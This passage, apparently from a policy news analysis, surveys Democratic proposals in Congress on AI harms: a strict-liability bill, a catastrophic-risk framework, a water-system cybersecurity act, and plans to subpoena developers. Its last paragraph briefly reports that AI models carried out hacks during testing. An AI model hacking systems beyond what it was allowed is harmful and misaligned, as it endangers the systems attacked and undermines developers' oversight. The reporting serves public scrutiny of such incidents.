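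Some of the plans predate the task force's meeting. Representative Lori Trahan released the CLAIM Act, her draft bill on strict liability, in early October. On the same day, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She would normally become the committee's chair in January.

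The December memo is meant to make reporting cheaper, but the strict liability in Trahan's draft would make it more expensive. Congress could reduce this conflict by adding a duty to report and a heavy penalty for hiding an attack.

Trump might accept a liability bill more readily than a licensing system, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent already favors holding developers liable. Without Trump's support, Democrats would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

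Other Democratic proposals would regulate operators directly. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026*, which would set cybersecurity requirements for drinking water and wastewater systems. The Environmental Protection Agency tried in 2023 to make states check water systems' cybersecurity, but withdrew the policy after three states and two industry groups challenged it in court. A statute would give the agency stronger legal authority, although small utilities would still need money to comply.

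Congress can investigate without Trump's signature. In early December, House Democrats signaled that they would examine the hacks AI models carried out during testing, and from January their committees can subpoena developers' logs and emails. They can also ask agencies for reports that companies submitted voluntarily. The exemptions that let agencies withhold these reports from journalists do not apply to Congress.
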